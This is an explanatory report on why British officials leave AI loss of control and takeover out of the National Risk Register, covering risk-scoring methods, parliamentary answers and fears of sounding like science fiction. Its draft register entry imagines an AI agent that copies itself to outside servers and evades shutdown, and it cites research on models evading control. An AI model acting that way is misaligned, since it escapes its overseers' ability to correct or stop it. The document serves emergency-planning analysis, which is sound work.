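# Why officials leave AI takeover out of national risk assessments: the political and credibility reasons they give

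## What is a national risk register, and what would an AI takeover entry look like?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies that could seriously harm the whole country, with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each one is. Ministries, emergency services, local councils and companies use it to prepare for the same dangers on the same assumptions. The British list, the National Risk Register (NRR), covers pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks, power failures and dozens of other events. It has no entry for AI systems escaping human control, and most other countries' lists have had none either. British ministers nevertheless began to warn of that danger in the second half of 2026. To weigh the several reasons officials have given for the gap, readers need to know how a risk gets onto the list and what an AI entry would have to contain.

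The UK's National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that central government and local emergency planners use. *National Risk Register 2025 edition* contains 89 risks under nine themes. *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, contains 95, counting eight linked scenarios. For the most sensitive risks, officials plot only a group's average score. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* states that officials do not publish or separately list some highly sensitive areas. A risk missing from the NRR may therefore still be in the NSRA, which outsiders cannot check.

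The register is meant for professionals in emergency planning, charities, academia, and business, including businesses that run critical infrastructure. Households can find advice on a separate government website. In England, 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders, write their own registers of the worst risks in their areas. None of these registers is meant to list every risk. The government picks risks that represent the wider range and plans for the consequences they share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, whatever the cause.

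### How a risk gets in

Each risk is assigned to a lead department, the ministry that already handles the subject day to day. It assesses the risk and makes sure that plans exist. An older NSRA method paper, released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes how a department could propose a new risk. The department wrote a rationale with references to original sources, and a cross-government steering group discussed it. The group considered whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry captured, and whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences. It also considered where the scenario would fall in the final ranking and what that would mean for planning.

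The paper also says there had to be a credible possibility of the event happening in the next two years, which generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, the test was credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. Officials placed a proposal "under review" if they judged that its impact was too small, its chance was too low, its consequences were too close to those of a more likely risk, its description was too specific to assess, or the evidence for it was too weak.

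Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. According to the older method paper, the scenario should be based on material such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026).

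The owner scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and departments estimate the chance from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, the period is two years because these threats change faster, and officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The 2026 edition uses the same likelihood bands and periods as the 2025 edition.

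Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the scores into one overall figure. The table shows the likelihood bands beside two of the example impact indicators from the 2025 edition. A risk's likelihood score can differ from its impact score.

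| Score | Likelihood within the period | Overall impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Both scales are logarithmic. Each likelihood band starts at five times the level of the one below, and the upper limits for deaths rise by the same factor. The lowest likelihood band is wide. The old threshold for entry, an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, comes to about 0.005% over five years, which is a fortieth of that band's upper limit. The top impact band has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people, a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands and human extinction would all get the same score for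 deaths.

The impact and likelihood scores place each risk on a five-by-five matrix, which lets planners compare risks as different as a heatwave and a cyber attack. In 2026, a pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which puts it near the top right corner. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside factors that might change the result. On the page for an individual risk, lines extending from its dot show the uncertainty, so a poorly understood risk can still be plotted, with long lines.

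### Why slow risks have a separate list

The NRR covers acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, are continuing challenges that gradually wear down the economy, national security or the way people live. The government also classes the effects of AI as chronic.

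Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office said it had left them out to make the register as usable as possible for resilience practitioners, and that they needed their own process. In 2025 the government added that ministries deal with chronic risks mainly by changing strategy and policy, so an emergency plan is of limited use. It also said that scoring probability and impact is less effective for these risks because they are systemic and enduring. Under the older NSRA method, however, departments did score chronic risks. They described each one as an increase in the problem over a set period and assessed that increase like any other scenario.

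The UK government published the replacement, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA), in July 2025. It covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science based it on literature reviews, workshops on possible futures and a map of how the risks affect one another. It describes trends, vulnerabilities and possible developments, where the NRR would give a percentage likelihood.

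A subject can be on both lists. Animal disease is one of the 26 chronic risks and also has four outbreak scenarios in the NRR. Terrorism and cyber attacks appear in both documents too. The government now requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to sudden events. A particular AI emergency could therefore still be classed as acute, even though AI is listed as a chronic risk.

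### Loss of control, takeover and misuse

Officials who discuss such an emergency usually call it loss of control, a term with no agreed meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, research papers and expert statements. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. They also differ on whether people could regain control.

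The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines loss of control in a way that suits emergency planning, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A faulty chatbot that its owner can switch off does not meet this definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two routes to such an outcome. People may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals.

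AI takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people. Writers often blur the two. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussion of loss of control typically concerns takeover by capable systems whose goals conflict with human ones, yet people can also lose control without any AI gaining it if disruption is severe enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives an example in which many AI systems compete for resources faster than people can supervise them, and drain an energy network or a financial market before anyone intervenes. This could be a national emergency even though no AI system has taken power.

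Stix and colleagues sort loss of control over AI by how much harm it does and how hard it is to stop. The mildest class, "deviation", covers events too small or too easily contained to meet the economic threshold for a national-level event in the American government's risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. A takeover belongs at or near the strict end, but much of what an emergency planner could act on is in the bounded class.

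Misuse is different because a person directs an AI system to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or to help design a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and malfunction as separate categories and puts loss of control under malfunction. The NRR already has room for misuse, since a cyber attack carried out with help from AI is still a cyber attack. A single incident can involve both misuse and loss of control. Someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which the Singapore document also recognises as a route to loss of control. If that person can no longer stop the system, the responders face a loss of control.

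### A draft entry

Entries in the NRR follow a template that covers the background, scenario, key assumptions, variations, capabilities needed for a response, and recovery. The unofficial sketch below applies those headings to a severe but recoverable loss of control, and adds the trigger and the owner.

| Field | What an entry could contain |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A company finds that one of its AI agents has copied itself to outside servers and is evading attempts to shut it down. |
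| Scenario | Copies spread through data centres in several countries and disrupt payments and communications. Authorities regain control after some weeks. |
| Key assumptions | Nobody is directing the system, and there is little warning. |
| Casualties | Mostly indirect deaths, from failures in health care and other essential services; number unknown. |
| Variations | A slow loss of control with no clear beginning; an accidental one involving many systems; a takeover, with control never regained. |
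| Response | Technical specialists, legal powers to disconnect data centres and networks, and contacts with foreign governments. |
| Recovery | Restoring services and checking that no working copy survives. |
| Owner | The department responsible for AI policy. |

The owner is the easiest field to fill. The obvious candidate was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), until the government abolished it in July 2026. DSIT ran AI policy and kept its own AI risk register, as the minister Dan Jarvis noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. Any owner would need help from the energy, telecommunications and defence ministries, as lead departments normally do.

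Casualties are much harder to estimate. In the 2025 pandemic entry, half the population falls ill, 4% of the sick need hospital treatment and 2.5% die. In a population of roughly 67 million, those rates give the published totals of about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. There are no such rates for loss of control because there has been no past disaster to measure. A department could borrow figures from existing entries, such as the one for a national power failure, but that would raise the steering group's earlier question of whether the scenario had any consequences of its own.

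The response field of an AI takeover entry would have to account for resistance. Unlike a broken power grid, an AI system pursuing its own goals might adapt to whatever responders try. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containing such a system from removing it, and warns that lifting the containment too early would put responders back where they started. Shutting down networks or power supplies would also do great harm, so the casualty estimate would have to include casualties caused by the response.

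The trigger is hard to define because an acute entry needs an identifiable event. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, says loss of control is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously". Planners can use the moment of discovery as the trigger, as the sketch does, but their plan would then start when somebody noticed the problem, perhaps long after control had begun to slip.

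Officials would have to classify an AI takeover before estimating its likelihood, and the register has no category for an adversary that is not a person. A takeover need not involve a human attacker, which suggests using the five-year period and methods based on data and modelling. But the Singapore document recommends studying what AI systems could do to undermine control, and how often and why they do it. Those two questions seem very similar to the capability and intent that officials assess for terrorists.

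Takeover is the hardest scenario to fit into the template, because the recovery field can't be filled in if nobody can regain control. Gruetzemacher accepts this and argues that cases where recovery is impossible call for investment beforehand to keep control recoverable, rather than a response plan. A department would probably score a version in which control can be regained and mention takeover under variations. It could also describe the risk without publishing a score, as the 2025 register does for a conventional military attack on the British mainland, which has its own page but does not appear on the matrix.

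## What do officials answer when asked why loss of control is not in the register?

When a member of Parliament asked the government in February 2026 why loss of control was not in the National Risk Register (NRR), the minister replied, in effect, that other documents already covered the risk. He did not call the scenario far-fetched or say that experts disagreed about it. His reply matters because it came from the Cabinet Office, which publishes the NRR. Two of the three documents he named are public, so the reply is also fairly easy to check.

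### AI in the published documents

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023*, published in August 2023, discusses AI briefly but has no entry for it. In the foreword, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, mentions AI as a source of both opportunities and risks. A later passage describes AI as a risk that the government was examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples are a rise in harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. In a separate box, the government promises a global summit on AI safety and a central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

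That box appears beside others on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The government had just removed chronic risks from the register, and *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) lists AI and these three subjects among those removed. Since the same rule excluded respectable subjects, embarrassment about AI is unlikely to have been the motive for it.

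On the day the register came out, Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, complained on Twitter that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it, Tech Monitor reported. He proposed a new sub-committee of the National Security Council to monitor the risks from AI.

The next edition, published in January 2025 under a Labour government, discussed AI more briefly. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) repeats the sentence about chronic and acute risks, with the same two examples, but omits the box. Its table of 26 chronic risks includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". Readers could see only the risks' titles because the analysis behind the table was still classified. None of the eleven entries listed as changed since 2023 concerns AI.

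The government published a version of that analysis six months later as the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA). If loss of control belongs among the chronic risks, it should be in the CRA's four-page chapter on AI, which the UK government said would focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. The chapter covers:

- biased decisions, poisoned training data, and breaches of privacy and copyright;
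- disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and images of child sexual abuse;
- lost jobs, lower income tax revenue, global inequality and energy use;
- a possible arms race between countries, which could make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

A diagram at the end of the chapter links AI to other risks, including the use of frontier AI to design biological weapons. Nothing in the chapter is about an AI system that people can no longer control. The closest is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

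Officials had material on loss of control when they wrote the CRA chapter. The Government Office for Science, which produced the CRA with the Cabinet Office, had discussed the subject in its October 2023 paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The House of Lords Library used that paper as a source for a briefing on loss of control. The CRA chapter cites an annex to the paper, but only for a point about AI systems passing exams and generating images.

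In July 2026 the government added seven risks to the NRR and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, according to Defence Online (2026). The additions include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, interference in the democratic process, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a similar list and says some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. The UK government's guide to the new edition also mentions disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network. Neither the guide nor the press reports mention an entry for loss of control.

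The guide treats AI as a chronic risk and one that worsens existing dangers. For example, it says AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out. In a progress report on its resilience plan published the same day, the UK Government (2026) placed AI under "longer term challenges", where it discussed jobs, cyber attacks on supply chains and deepfakes.

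Darren Jones, by now Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament. In a statement quoted by Defence Online, he said AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks and also offered "huge opportunities for our economy and security". His complaint from 2023 would apply fairly well to the guide to his own edition. But he had complained about AI in general, and he may think the new cyber entries address it. Still, a change of government put a critic of the register in charge of presenting it, and no loss-of-control entry followed, which suggests the obstacle lies less in the views of particular ministers than in how the system sorts risks.

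### The exchange of February 2026

On 20 February, Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the NRR would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, a minister of state there, replied five days later that the government kept all risks in the register under review. He added that the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, and that the CRA incorporated them. He also said that the technology department, DSIT, had an AI Risk Register that included loss-of-control scenarios and covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK".

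Jarvis said that AI is a chronic risk, that chronic risks go in another document, and that DSIT is handling this one. The natural reading is that this is why loss of control is not in the register, but he did not say so. He also did not answer yes or no, or say that the scenario had failed any test for entry.

Only Jarvis's reference to the AI Risk Register answers Mohamed's question. The 2025 edition describes the implications of AI as both chronic and acute, but Jarvis mentioned only the chronic part. The CRA covers other challenges of AI but not the one Mohamed asked about.

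Much of the reply was also standard text. Jarvis had used it the previous October in the Cabinet Office's *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer on how the government considered climate tipping points when it prepared the January 2025 register. Both answers open with the same sentence about "an ever-changing and growing set of risks", include the same sentence about keeping risks under review, and then refer the reader to the CRA. Only the climate answer explains that the NRR deals with acute events likely to occur in the next two to five years.

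This similarity helps the government's case because it shows that the Cabinet Office did not invent an excuse just for AI. But it also means officials could have written most of the reply without thinking about loss of control.

### The AI Risk Register

In autumn 2023, DSIT set up the central team promised earlier that year, the Central AI Risk Function. It brings together policymakers and AI experts to identify, assess and prepare for risks from AI, and it maintains the AI Risk Register. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament in September 2024 that the register helped the government track individual risks and reduce their likelihood and impact. Her Conservative predecessor, Saqib Bhatti, when asked about the criteria for recording a risk, had said the team would take a holistic view and look at factors that cut across many risks.

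Few people outside government seem to have known about the register. It had existed since 2023, but parliamentarians asked in September and December 2024 whether ministers intended to introduce one. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied to the December question that the government was considering "how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks". Ministers don't refer to a published version in any of these answers, so outsiders can't tell from them how officials describe loss of control, how likely they think it is, or when they added it.

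Jarvis's disclosure still shows that by February 2026 officials had judged loss of control worth identifying and assessing, so a lack of awareness in government can't explain its absence from the NRR. The House of Lords Library briefing supports this, recording that the Central AI Risk Function works with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's model-testing body, to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control.

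The same briefing describes a study of emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents, which the government commissioned from the research organisation RAND. RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detecting such incidents. It also recommended that developers prepare containment measures they could use quickly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. RAND published the study on 30 July 2025, about three weeks after the CRA appeared. The government had already commissioned this advice on handling loss of control as an emergency when it classed AI as a chronic risk.

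However, the AI Risk Register has looser criteria than the NRR. It covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks, so it can include scenarios that officials think extremely unlikely, while the NRR takes only events that would do substantial harm nationally and are plausible within a few years. Officials may have assessed loss of control and decided that it did not qualify for the NRR. Jarvis did not say this, though his answer is compatible with it.

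The scenario could be in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and missing only from the public version, the NRR. The NRR has followed the structure and content of the NSRA since 2023, and the government's stated policy is to leave information out only for a specific reason, such as national security. Secrecy about the subject itself seems an unlikely reason, since Jarvis named the scenario in a public answer. The government can also name a risk without publishing the details. The CRA lists end-to-end encryption among its 26 risks but has no chapter on it, because the analysis was under review.

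### The case for using another document

The best argument for Jarvis's position is that the government plans for consequences shared by different risks, so a separate AI entry might give the local responders who use the NRR nothing new to do. A county emergency planner can prepare for a flood by finding shelters and arranging pumps, but can do very little about an AI system copying itself between data centres abroad. The county would experience a failure of payments, telephones or electricity. The NRR already has entries for those, and the 2026 edition added more.

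Preventing loss of control is also mostly specialist work that has to happen well before any emergency. It involves testing models, researching ways to keep them under control and perhaps regulating their developers. The government deals with chronic risks similarly, through policy changes. A team of AI experts can follow the work on loss of control better than a county planner can.

The argument is much weaker for the NRR's other readers. Companies that run critical infrastructure also use it, and central government uses the NSRA, on which it is based. A telecommunications company or a data-centre operator could decide in advance how to isolate affected systems and whom to call. Ministers could check whether they had the legal power to order a shutdown. Stix and colleagues wrote their report on loss of control partly to give policymakers tools they could use immediately. Planning for shared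 consequences also works best when the cause is no longer active, and an AI system that resists containment could keep causing new failures while responders dealt with the old ones.

Besides, the register already includes several risks that local planners can do little about, such as disruption to global oil trade routes, attacks on space systems and a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies. The government evidently thinks it useful for planners to know about these risks anyway.

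### Who has to prepare

The choice of document affects who can read about a risk and who has to do something about it.

| | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis | AI Risk Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Public | Public | Government; ministers' answers mention no public version |
| Who maintains it | Cabinet Office, with a lead department for each risk | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | Central AI Risk Function, set up in DSIT |
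| Updates | When evidence or risks change | New analysis planned before the end of this Parliament | Continuous, according to ministers |
| Loss of control | No known entry | Absent from the AI chapter | Included, according to Jarvis |
| What follows from a listing | The lead department must see that plans for response and recovery exist | Readers get examples of policies, which may not be current ones | Officials track the risk and try to reduce it |

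The last row is the most serious problem for the government's answer. The UK Government says that, under the lead-department system, a department is accountable for planning, response and recovery. The ministers who described the AI Risk Register said that its team prepares for risks, but they did not say who must write a response plan for loss of control or whether anyone has written one.

Also on 20 February 2026, DSIT received a written question about what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied on 5 March that AISI was researching whether models could evade human control and how prone they were to act against their developers' intentions. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems to their intended goals, and said the government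 would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. He named no coordinating mechanism and did not mention the AI Risk Register or the Central AI Risk Function.

Asked in another question from the same day how adequate the government's risk modelling for frontier AI was, Narayan described AISI's role in making the evaluation of AI risks more rigorous, but did not assess the modelling. The Cabinet Office had referred Parliament to DSIT's register, and DSIT described research when asked about preparedness. There may be a plan that ministers prefer not to discuss, but on the public record, the existence of the AI Risk Register does not show that any department has to be ready for loss of control.

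The government abolished DSIT that July, so anyone following up Jarvis's answer would first have to find out who took over the register.

The NRR has its own weaknesses on this point. After the 2023 edition, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that the government name in the register the department or team responsible for each risk, especially where a risk cuts across departments. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank's September 2025 study of Britain's readiness for security incidents involving AI, warned that the risk of major incidents was growing as AI became more powerful and more widely used. An NRR entry would at least give Parliament a lead department to question about its plan, though it would not guarantee that the plan was good.

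### Can a sudden loss of control be a chronic risk?

Jarvis classed AI as a whole as a chronic risk, and much of what the CRA describes, such as the effect on jobs, is chronic. But Mohamed had asked about particular scenarios, and at least some of those would be acute. For example, an AI agent that escaped its developer's control and disabled a payment system would cause an immediate emergency.

A subject can be on both the chronic and acute lists, as animal disease is. The 2026 edition has a close parallel to AI. Growing reliance on digital platforms is one of the 26 chronic risks, but the government still added "digital resilience failure" as an acute risk.

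Jarvis's classification has some support. Loss of control may well develop gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects, with people handing over more and more decisions until they can't easily take them back. Such a process has no clear starting point, and policy is the right tool for stopping it early. But a gradual cause can still lead to a sudden crisis, as the government accepts when it explains how climate change makes floods worse.

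The government has become stricter about how it connects chronic risks to acute ones. In October 2025 Jarvis wrote that the government "encouraged" policymakers to consider how the two might interact. By July 2026, the people responsible for each acute risk had to provide evidence of those interactions. The change brings AI into the assessment of many emergencies, but only as something that aggravates a risk already on the list. For example, the department responsible for a cyber-attack entry must consider criminals who use AI. The rule does not require anyone to write a scenario in which an AI system causes the emergency without any criminal involvement.

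The government also says it separates chronic risks because they are too systemic and enduring for ordinary estimates of likelihood and impact. That reason fits a gradual change in society better than an incident that either happens or does not happen within five years. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary that uses the British assessment as a benchmark, estimates a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system in the next five years. That would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood in the NRR. The estimate is a judgement that is not based on past cases, so it is poor evidence of how likely the event is, but it does show that the scenario can be scored on the British scale.

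Lack of precedent may explain the omission better than the chronic label does. Several changes in the 2026 edition followed real events. The CrowdStrike outage led to the entry on digital resilience, reported attacks on the water sector led to another entry, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal informed the revised assessment of a national power failure. Officials have no similar loss-of-control disaster to draw on. But precedent can't be a requirement, because the register includes a nuclear miscalculation even though no country has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another by mistake. Jarvis did not mention precedent in his reply to Mohamed.

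## Do officials avoid the subject because it sounds like science fiction?

Officials probably do avoid the subject to some extent because it sounds like science fiction. British leaders who warned about loss of control often added that they were not being alarmist or talking about films, and a few people in policy jobs have told researchers that talk of catastrophe puts their colleagues off. But none of these leaders said that fear of ridicule had kept the scenario out of the National Risk Register, and Jarvis did not mention it when Parliament asked him about the omission. These statements help explain how officials talk about the risk, but they are weaker evidence of why officials left it off the register.

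### How British leaders raised it

On 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the Conservative prime minister said in a speech that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He immediately added that people did not need to lose sleep over it, that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued that leaders had to act, because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest developers were giving the same warning.

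Sunak presented this as the right speech to give rather than the easy one. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, teased him for it the same day, recalling that a scientist had called him "Dr Death" during the Covid pandemic and suggesting that "Dr Doom" now suited him better.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, was blunter at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The quoted extract contains no disclaimer about films or alarmism.

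McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was more careful. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), his annual speech of 16 October 2025, covered AI only after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said MI5 needed to consider future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He then said that he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scare-mongering", that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and that he was on the whole an optimist about technology. He ended by saying that AI might never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could cause.

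McCallum may have been protecting himself from mockery, but he was also pointing out that an AI system could do great damage without the malice that machines usually have in films. The point is worth making because García Martínez reports that some people assume an AI system has to be conscious or evil before it can scheme against its developers. The disclaimer had mixed success with journalists. Insurance Journal (2025) still mentioned a system that becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity, while The Independent (2025) reported soberly that British spies had begun work on the potential risk from rogue AI.

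Three months later the government repeated the disclaimer. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, had secured a short debate on McCallum's speech, and he asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. Replying for the government on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong said the MI5 warning was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios" but about responsibility (Hansard, 2026). He accepted that superintelligence could pose risks, and spoke of testing models and building a shared scientific understanding, but did not use the word "extinction". He also said that the true danger was "failing to think enough", which suggests he was not trying to dismiss the subject.

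These speeches show that leaders expect the comparison with films and try to deal with it in advance. The speeches can't be used to count the people who avoid the subject because of that comparison, since those people don't give speeches about it.

### How fear of ridicule would work

Suppose an official thinks loss of control belongs in the register. She has to write a rationale and defend it to colleagues from across government, many of whom work on floods, disease or terrorism. If they find the idea silly, she loses credibility at once. They may take her next proposal less seriously, and her managers may start to doubt her judgement. If she keeps quiet, she will be blamed only if the disaster happens while she is still responsible for the subject, and even then she will share the blame with everyone else who kept quiet.

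As an invented example, suppose an official is certain to be embarrassed if she speaks up and has a 1% chance of being blamed if she stays silent, and that the blame would hurt her career 20 times as much as the embarrassment. Her expected loss from silence is then only a fifth of her loss from speaking. The disaster would harm the public vastly more than the blame would harm her, but the public's loss is not part of her private calculation.

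Whether an official raises the subject depends more on what she believes her colleagues think than on what they actually think. Several of them might share her worry about AI takeover. But if each expects the others to scoff, nobody raises the subject, and each takes the silence as proof that the others would have scoffed. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last for years even if nobody in the room is hostile to the idea.

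If this explanation is right, we would expect senior people to speak first, because they can better withstand a loss of credibility, and to hedge what they say. That fits Sunak and McCallum well. Speaking should also become less risky for others once someone respected has done so. In the January debate, Fairfax put McCallum's words into the title of his question, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative, pointed out that the fears came from "the head of MI5 no less".

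*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists association with science fiction among the things that could spoil public discussion of AI. It argues that if planning for safer AI reminds people of exciting stories, they might take it less seriously than its importance deserves. This was a conjecture, and the passage offers no evidence from government.

### What people in government told researchers

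There is little research on officials' private views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys of political elites are rarer than surveys of the public or of AI experts. It found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Two small interview projects come closer to the question of ridicule.

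In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 whose roles covered policy on AI or biotechnology. The interviewees included civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people in companies and civil society. The researchers started with trusted contacts, found further interviewees through them, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

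One interviewee had tried to alert decision-makers to the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. This person said talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that policymakers who work on reducing risks would see it as "too far out". The interviewee thought "tail end risk mitigation" was closer to terms policymakers already used. Another interviewee, who had moved from government research to civil society, looked forward to being able to mention such work to a four-star general and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper".

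These two remarks are the most direct evidence that people who raise extreme risks worry about their reputations, but they come from only two people and concern catastrophic risks in general. The interviewee who feared looking like a doomsday prepper also blamed a lack of time for the neglect of distant dangers, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs." Nathan and Hyams give that explanation considerable weight, arguing that catastrophic risks often lose out almost by accident because political attention is overstretched. They also say their sample is too small to generalize about policymakers. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer officials had reason to think about advanced AI, so attitudes may well have changed since.

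The second project concerned "futures" units, the teams that help governments think about long-term change. Heng (2023), in *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy*, draws on interviews with officials in Britain and Singapore. Most of the British interviews took place in autumn 2022. Heng recalls that when he raised the existential risk from AI with some civil servants, one asked if he meant "something like those Terminator movies". He doesn't say which government they worked for. His paper also refers to policymakers' "allergic reaction" to existential risk, but that phrase comes from a futures consultancy in London, not from officials. A consultancy also suggested presenting such risks in a boring, routine way, as things that could go wrong on a policymaker's watch.

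The same paper shows, however, that British officials don't object to fiction itself. The Royal Air Force published a booklet of stories by its own personnel about what the service might look like in 2040, and the Government Office for Science recommends game-like exercises for thinking about the future. Officials risk little by imagining things in a workshop, but they may start to feel embarrassed when they propose a scenario for a list that obliges a department to write a plan.

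### What happened when campaigners asked politicians

ControlAI, the campaign group García Martínez works for, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff have spent two years raising the subject with British politicians in person. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew little about AI, and one staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

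ControlAI asked each politician to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. People had warned it at the start that lawmakers would never back such strong wording, but one in three of those it briefed did. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports a later total of 140 briefings, all but 14 of them given to politicians in person. In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-writer reported that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. They put the success rate at about half among politicians who had not already supported the cause before a meeting. They say that only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when the campaign began.

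If these figures are right, the people who predicted that politicians would refuse were too pessimistic, as one would expect if people overestimate how much others will scoff. But all the figures come from campaigners or their allies. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest the assessment declares. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say "I think this is stupid", so many of those who attended a meeting but didn't sign could have privately found the subject ridiculous.

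The statement is also easier to sign than it first appears, because politicians don't have to say in their own voice that AI could cause human extinction. The text notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company bosses have called reducing that risk a global priority. Signatories themselves say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems.

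García Martínez recommends the same approach in meetings. A campaigner who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" has to prove it, but can rely on the famous signatories' authority by opening with the list of their names instead. Campaigners would hardly need this advice if credibility were not a problem. Still, the campaign's evidence is about legislators, mostly backbenchers, who don't write the register. lgonza counts only about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI.

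### Is it reasonable to leave out a scenario because it sounds strange?

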